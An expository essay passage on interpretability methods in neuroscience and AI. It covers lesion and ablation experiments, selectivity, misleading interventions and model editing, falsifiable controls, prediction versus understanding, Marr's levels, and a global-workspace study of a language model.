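Jonas and Kording also disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200 and stopped only one in 186. (These counts add up to one more than the chip's total number of transistors.) By the usual logic of such experiments, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would count as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

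An invented fault shows what is wrong with this name. Suppose that a transistor helps an adder to carry a 1 into the next column, and that disabling it fixes the carry at 0:

| Sum | Correct result | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 |

If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds 1 and 1 while it starts, it is the only one that fails. The experiment correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but we cannot tell from the name which other programs would fail. Knowing that the transistor carries the 1 lets us predict trouble for any program that adds 1 and 1, including games nobody has tried, and predict that a version of Donkey Kong without this sum would start normally.

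According to Jonas and Kording, disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neuroscientists also have difficulty isolating a single operation, since even a simple task for an animal involves attention, perception and movement together.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) had made a similar complaint about his own field. As Jonas and Kording recount, he imagined biologists studying radios by shooting metal particles at many identical ones and recording which damaged part went with which fault. His test of understanding was whether someone could repair a broken radio. A list of damaged parts and faults may help with a repair, but it does not explain how a radio turns a signal into sound.

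### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

A small team designed the 6502 chip in a few years, while brains evolved. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, work in parallel and typically have thousands of times as many inputs. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, trying to explain the brain as an engineer would explain a chip may be the wrong goal.

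Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but think many should make the chip *easier* to analyse. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can record or change anything. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

This is a good reply for tuning curves, since a neuron's activity can also track a variable that the neuron doesn't help compute. It is weaker for methods that study whole populations, because they look for variables spread over many units, and chip designers have little reason to spread a variable this way. The experiment shows that standard methods can give tidy results without explaining a system, but it doesn't show how often this happens with brains.

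Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a closer stand-in for the brain, because they learn their tasks and their units work much like simplified neurons. Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained network uses, since a researcher who knows the answer may steer the method towards it. She would instead judge a method by whether it suggests an experiment that turns out as predicted. For example, if a method separates a network's activity into a part that follows the digit in a picture and a part that follows the noise, removing the noise part should make the network better at recognising digits.

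### Do the units with clear meanings matter most?

Researchers had already begun to test one of neuroscience's favourite tools, the selectivity of single units, in artificial networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit of an image classifier preferred one class of images:

selectivity = (average for the preferred class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

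A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for all other images scores 0.8 for selectivity. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. If selective units contribute most to performance, removing them should reduce it the most.

Greater selectivity did not mean greater importance. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as curves.

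Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same weak link with overall accuracy but thought overall accuracy was the wrong measure. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. An average drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes is a net total of about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class most affected.

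The bed unit therefore matters for the places its name suggests, which the average had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also removed ten units in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units hardly changed it. This comparison is less informative, because removing units chosen for their effect on accuracy is bound to lower it.

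Removing units from a trained network has other limits. A backup elsewhere in the network can hide a unit's importance, as with the XOR circuits. The rest of the network has also adapted to the unit during training, so removing it cannot show whether the network needed such a unit in the first place.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training, by minimising

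classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. Discouraging selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another network, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about two points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. When the researchers checked, they found that the networks had not merely moved the selectivity from single units to directions across several units.

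This is strong evidence that image classifiers can work without class-selective units. But an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has, as the one with the bed unit did. Removing such units does more damage early in training than later, according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023).

The harm from rewarding selectivity also bears on disentanglement, since it suggests that training for units that are easy to name may lower accuracy.

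### The right effect by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an interchange intervention on a direction across several units can change the output as expected even when that direction does not carry the variable. The change may work through a normally inactive pathway, which they call dormant. This matters because researchers often conclude from the expected change that the part they overwrote carries the variable.

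An invented network with three units shows how. Its input x is either −1 or 1.

x → U → output

x → W (no further connection)

D → output (D is 0 for every ordinary input)

The output is U + 2D. Since D is always 0, the network simply copies x through U. Now suppose a researcher believes that the sum W + D carries x. The sum does equal x for every input, so the first check succeeds. She then runs the network on −1 and raises W and D by equal amounts until their sum is 1, its value for the other input:

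| | U | W | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input −1 after the change | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes exactly as if x had changed, although U still has its old value. The sum W + D correlates with x because of W and affects the output because of D, but neither unit does both. Setting the sum to 0, again by changing both units equally, would also mislead her, because the output would become 0 for both inputs, just as it does when she removes U.

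She could discover the mistake by changing the units one at a time. Copying W or D alone from the other input doesn't change the output, but copying U alone does. In a large network, where a direction may involve hundreds of units, she could separate the part of the direction that affects later layers from the part that doesn't. If the part with an effect hardly varies with x on ordinary inputs, the direction does not normally carry x to the output. Makelov and colleagues want more evidence before anyone calls a direction faithful, but they do not reject such interventions.

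Editing experiments can mislead in another way. Researchers often support a claim about where a language model stores a fact by editing the model there and checking whether its answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show that the change had to be made there, that it is best made there, or that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger. The paper reports surprising differences between where causal methods locate facts and where editing works.

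Here is a simple case, again invented:

question about the Louvre → stage 1 finds "Paris" → stage 2 writes "Paris"

To get the answer "Rome", a developer can change what stage 1 finds or make stage 2 write "Rome" whenever it receives "Paris". Both edits work, although only stage 1 stores the Louvre's location, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. The stage 2 edit would also make the system answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of France, but the developer would notice such errors only if she asked about something other than the Louvre.

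The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that such results should also worry neuroscientists, since they often conclude that neurons are responsible for a behaviour because stimulating or silencing them changes it. The article adds that a low-dimensional summary can describe a network well on familiar data but fail on new data. It says neuroscientists still use these tools largely because they have not yet devised better ones.

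The worry is reasonable, though we cannot tell from artificial examples how common these illusions are in brains. They are harder to detect in brains because an experimenter who stimulates a patch of cortex activates many neurons at once and records only some of them, whereas a researcher with three units can inspect U, W and D separately.

### Controls that could expose an artefact

Researchers cannot try every possible intervention. A network with only 30 units has more than a billion groups of units they could silence, and each additional unit doubles that number. They therefore need a hypothesis that specifies which interventions to try and which result would prove it wrong.

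In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos complain that the field often relied on striking pictures and intuitive stories. They show how to improve a vague claim in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without mattering. A better hypothesis is that removing them lowers accuracy. Their strong version predicts that removing curve-selective units will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a rival hypothesis: if the network relies more on a direction spread over many units, removing that direction should do more damage than removing the curve-selective units.

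Even the strong version needs another check, because removing a direction can do damage through a dormant pathway. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did, but still face structural limits. It argues that a claim about the cause of a model's fault is falsifiable only if it has a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

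Five controls would have caught most of the mistakes above:

- Predict what will happen in a case that played no part in forming the explanation, such as a fourth game. "Donkey Kong transistor" makes no such prediction, and "it carries the 1" does.
- Make a comparable change elsewhere. If editing another stage works equally well, the edit says little about where the model stores the fact.
- Measure each behaviour separately, including those that should stay the same. This reveals both the damage to bedrooms and the unwanted new capital of France.
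- Remove groups of units as well as single ones, in case there are backups, and try more than one replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero.
- Check whether the altered activations ever occur on ordinary inputs, and whether the part that affects the output normally varies with the supposed variable. The direction W + D fails both checks.

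## Is explaining a network the same task as explaining a brain?

Neuroscientists also use neural networks as models of the brain. These networks are much better than older models at predicting how neurons in the visual system will respond to a new picture. But a researcher who doesn't understand how the network works may be able to predict a neuron's responses without being able to explain them.

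### Better predictions, less understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists give up understanding to get accurate predictions. One of her cases is research on the motor cortex that tries to infer an intended arm movement from the firing of neurons. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, and adds up these directions in proportion to how strongly the neurons fire. If a "down" neuron fires at strength 8 and a "left" neuron at strength 3, the predicted movement is 8 units down and 3 to the left. Anyone can see without calculating that more firing from the "left" neuron would turn the arm further left.

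The method makes some false assumptions, such as that the preferred directions are spread evenly, but researchers used it for nearly three decades. Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, have since decoded movements faster and more accurately, but even their builders cannot describe how the predicted movement depends on the neurons' firing.

Models of vision changed in the same way. Early models of cells in the retina and the first visual area, V1, added up the light in different parts of a cell's field of view. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on natural images. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, succeed on both. One trained only on visual noise, like the static on an untuned television, even predicted responses to films of real scenes fairly well.

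Under Chirimuuta's test of understanding, which she borrows from physics, scientists should be able to recognise a theory's typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. The old models pass because people can draw them as circuits, know their assumptions, can read the function they compute, and can rely on this function being roughly linear. The networks have none of these advantages. Chirimuuta doubts that better tools will make them as easy to understand, since a network's function, even written out in full, would be nonlinear and have far more terms. A network's success also doesn't explain why the neurons compute this function and not another.

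Her argument is mainly about networks that researchers train on recordings of neurons. The units in these networks need not correspond to anything in the brain. In another common approach, researchers train a network to recognise objects, then check whether its layers predict activity in the *ventral visual stream*, the brain areas that run from V1 through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Most of the dispute over whether networks explain vision is about this approach.

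Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from understanding the thing it models. In their example, five factors determine a system's behaviour. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has all five, but she always forgets the last one. With some invented numbers, the example looks like this:

true value = 0.8 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 29.5

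Bob's prediction = 10 + 5 = 15

Alice's prediction = 8 + 4.5 + 14 + 2 = 28.5

Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she understands the system better. This is a fair objection to treating simple models as the only route to understanding. It does not show that large networks provide understanding, because Alice can keep most of her model in her head. Crook and Kästner accept that this is an empirical question, and propose a procedure for finding out:

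1. Train a network on a task that matters to the animal.
2. Compare its behaviour with what is already known about the animal.
3. Use interpretability methods to work out how the network does the task.
4. Turn the findings into hypotheses about the brain.
5. Test these hypotheses with the usual methods of neuroscience.

Their best example comes from V4, where in 2023 Konstantin Willeke and others designed images that excited single neurons in macaques as strongly as possible. The neurons fell into groups that preferred, for example, eye-like shapes, fur or curves, and the images strikingly resembled those preferred by units in InceptionV1. The researchers suggested using networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours. The example stops at step 4, so it supports using the procedure to generate hypotheses but doesn't yet show that those hypotheses are correct.

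### A question with several answers

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think the dispute can't be resolved as it stands, because the two sides use different standards of explanation. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, for example, describe networks as "runnable abstractions", which leave out most biological detail but which researchers can run on a picture to compare the results with the brain's. Such an abstraction can explain how the brain recognises objects without revealing much of the causal structure. Jeffrey Bowers and others expect a closer match, and point out that networks tend to classify pictures by texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

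Colaço and colleagues ask researchers to state what they mean by an explanation, what they want to explain, which features of the network they attribute to the brain, how much of the phenomenon these features cover, and what has to be intelligible to whom. Nobody claims, for instance, that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons, so a mismatch in these numbers is no objection. Some researchers do claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas. In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tested this by translating brain activity into a network's activations. The network classified pictures as usual only when the activity went into a late layer, even if it came from early visual areas. This counts against the claim that layers correspond to areas, but not against the claim that brains and networks face similar problems.

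The advice is sensible but easy to abuse. A defender of networks could stop attributing a feature to the brain whenever it fails a test, so no result would count against the model. Researchers should therefore list the features they expect to match before making the comparison.

### Two kinds of interpretability

Even researchers who agree on a standard may want different things from the same network. In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) point out that AI researchers ask how a model's parts contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need to match the parts with something in the brain, such as an area or the feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

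Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. An AI researcher could explain every weight in a circuit that detects curves without learning whether V4 contains such a circuit. A neuroscientist could find a layer that predicts V4's activity almost perfectly and still not know what it computes. Kar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of research share some techniques but can proceed independently. Crook and Kästner's procedure, however, needs both kinds of research.

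To match a network with a brain, researchers usually fit a mapping that predicts brain activity from the network's features. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, distinguish three senses in which such a mapping can be interpretable, from the strictest to the loosest:

- *Each weight has a meaning.* The features have names, and the mapping is linear. An invented example is response = 0.7 × faces + 0.1 × vertical lines.
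- *The two sets of representations correspond.* A linear mapping predicts brain activity from a layer with thousands of nameless features. The weights reveal little by themselves, but the fit suggests that the layer and the brain area represent pictures in similar ways.
- *The features have a description as a group.* If "phonological features", which describe speech sounds, predict activity in a brain area, that area's activity reflects them. Any mapping will do.

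The comparison of β-VAE latents with single face cells aimed at the strictest sense. Its weakness is that the brain may use features people have no words for. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which "face-responsive" neurons fired more strongly for images generated by a network than for natural pictures of faces.

The loosest sense permits claims that are true but almost useless. A region's response to a picture depends on the picture's pixels, so a flexible enough mapping could predict one from the other, and "this region reflects the pixels" would count as true. A flexible mapping can also turn the features of an early layer into those of a late one, which would hide the difference between them. Complex mappings caused the same problem in tests of causal abstraction, where they let the wrong algorithm pass. Ivanova and colleagues recommend measuring a mapping's complexity instead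 of only asking whether it is linear.

### Explaining the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording would rather explain how a network learns than what it has learned. They think most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, and that much of the world has no short description. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No rule generates these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress image classifiers to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

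A network's architecture, objective and learning rule fit into a few equations. They are more useful than a list of its trained weights, which helps with little beyond the task the network already does.

Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of brains. Human DNA can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes, and much of that is redundant or has nothing to do with the brain. The genes' instructions for anatomy and learning should therefore be easier to describe than what a person has learned. So they think neuroscientists should look for the objective, architecture and learning rule that would have produced the responses they record. They also think neuroscientists should map the wiring patterns that genes probably determine, and focus less on which neuron connects to which.

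Other neuroscientists hope for something in between, like temperature and pressure, which describe a gas without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails for complicated abilities, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

A study of working memory by Leo Kozachkov and others (2022), which Crook and Kästner describe, shows how this kind of explanation can work. The researchers trained recurrent networks to remember items during a delay. In some of them, using a connection briefly changed its strength. Both kinds of network were robust to distractions, but those with the brief changes were more robust to the loss of connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. The comparison suggests what such changes do for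 memory, and it didn't require interpreting individual weights.

But a short recipe of architecture, objective and learning rule leaves out what people most need to know when they rely on a particular model. The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because of a pattern in the hospital records. The recipe contains nothing about asthma, and it would have produced a different rule from different records. Even adding the records to the recipe may not be enough to explain the rule, because the random starting weights also matter. A hospital using the model is like a surgeon who has to find where one patient's brain handles speech before removing tissue nearby. A theory of how brains learn language would narrow the search, but the surgeon would still have to examine that patient's brain.

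Lillicrap and Kording also seem too pessimistic about trained networks. They say that a useful description of a network would let people write its code without training. Researchers have since rebuilt a small part of InceptionV1, its curve detection, by hand. According to Crook and Kästner, this part has more than 50,000 parameters but carries out an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. Knowledge about curves may be much easier to compress than knowledge about balloons, so this result does not show that the whole network has a short description.

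### What experimenters can do to a network

Several differences make a trained network easier to study than a brain:

| | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers can read and change every internal value | They record some of the neurons and can precisely control even fewer |
| Repetition | The same input produces the same activations | Responses vary from trial to trial |
| Measurement | The recorded values are exact | Electrodes add noise, and fMRI measures neurons only indirectly |
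| Purpose | Developers wrote the training objective | Researchers have to infer what evolution favoured |

Experiments require far fewer trials when runs can be repeated exactly. Suppose a neuron fires about 10 spikes per trial with a standard deviation of 3, and silencing another neuron lowers the average to 9. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the experimenter needs 72 trials with the silencing and 72 without, since 3 × √(2/72) = 0.5. In a network, one run with the silencing and one without give the exact effect on that input.

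These advantages justify a higher standard of proof for networks than for brains. Researchers studying a network can rule out mistakes that a neuroscientist may have no way to detect, such as confusing a dormant pathway with the normal one.

Knowing a network's training objective is only of limited help in explaining it. For example, we know that developers train a language model to predict text, among other things, but we cannot tell from that whether it will deceive a user. Brains might also be easier to understand than artificial networks in some ways. Lillicrap and Kording mention strong modularity, nearly linear behaviour or even a high level of noise as possible reasons.

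### Marr's three levels

Full access to the parts is not enough in any case. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the map alone could not explain how the worm behaves. They recommend a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register:

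- At the *computational* level, the register adds prices.
- At the *algorithmic* level, it represents the prices in some way, perhaps as decimal numbers, and follows a series of steps, such as adding the last digits first and carrying a 1 if necessary.
- At the *implementation* level, gears or transistors carry out these steps.

A computational description of the lending network is that it approves applicants whose income is larger than their debt. Rival algorithms for this are subtracting the debt from the income and subtracting the debt twice from the total of income and debt. The implementation is units A and B. A network with units C and D has the same computational description but a different implementation, so two researchers could both be right if one called the networks the same and the other called them different.

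Researchers can study deception by an AI system at three levels. At the computational level, they ask what counts as deceiving and under which conditions the system does it. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the system represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they look for the units and layers responsible. According to He and colleagues, interpretability research has concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational one. Someone who searches for "deception units" before deciding what counts as deception may find units for something else, such as fiction.

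The levels also constrain one another. A network with four layers cannot perform a hundred successive steps before producing its next word, so its structure rules out algorithms that need that many. But the constraints may still leave several candidates, as they do for the lending network. The levels also describe a system that already works, so how it came to work that way is a separate question.

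### A global workspace in a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a theory from neuroscience to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain consists of many specialised processes, most of which run without awareness. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" shared by these processes. People can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The researchers looked for something in the model with the same role as this workspace.

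They started from the ability to report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's scores for every word it might write, now or later. It averages the effects over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer / change in this layer)

The averaging matters because an activation can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a direction represents "Spanish". If a prompt asks the model to answer "yes" whenever a text is in Spanish, the direction makes "yes" more likely. Effects like this, which depend on the particular prompt, should mostly cancel out over many prompts, while the tendency to make the model write "Spanish" remains. The lens finds one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that combine a few of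 these directions.

According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, but it contained steps the model never wrote down. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space content likewise harmed flexible reasoning much more than basic abilities.

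The method guarantees some of the resemblance to a workspace. The lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model writes, so they unsurprisingly affect many kinds of answer. The hidden 9 and the unchanged Spanish text are better evidence because the method does not guarantee them. A direction could influence the model's reports without taking part in arithmetic the model doesn't write out, and the swap could have disrupted everything the model did with Spanish.

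The theory also suggested new tests. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop its best-known neural version, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation and discussed drafts with one of the researchers. They asked about *ignition*, the sudden rather than gradual rise in brain activity when a faint stimulus becomes conscious, and about whether holding one thing in mind interferes with another, as it does in people. In added analyses, Anthropic's researchers found that when evidence was ambiguous, the model's early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space of later layers quickly settled on one possibility. They also found that holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic. These results fit the theory, but Gurnee and colleagues still consider it unclear whether the competition between possibilities resembles ignition in the brain.

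The J-space resembles the brain's workspace mostly at Marr's computational level, so it shouldn't be treated as a map of the prefrontal cortex. The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep information active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each new word. Dehaene and Naccache also expect the brain to have neurons specialised for the workspace, but the J-space uses directions across units that also represent other things.

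The two teams also differ on what the result means for consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the study, concludes that the study doesn't show whether Claude has it.

The theory was most useful for suggesting a new kind of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new content from the J-space undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence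 that the J-space affects what the model does, but weaker evidence that the model resembles a brain, because the prediction needs only the link between what a model might say and how it reasons, not global workspace theory.
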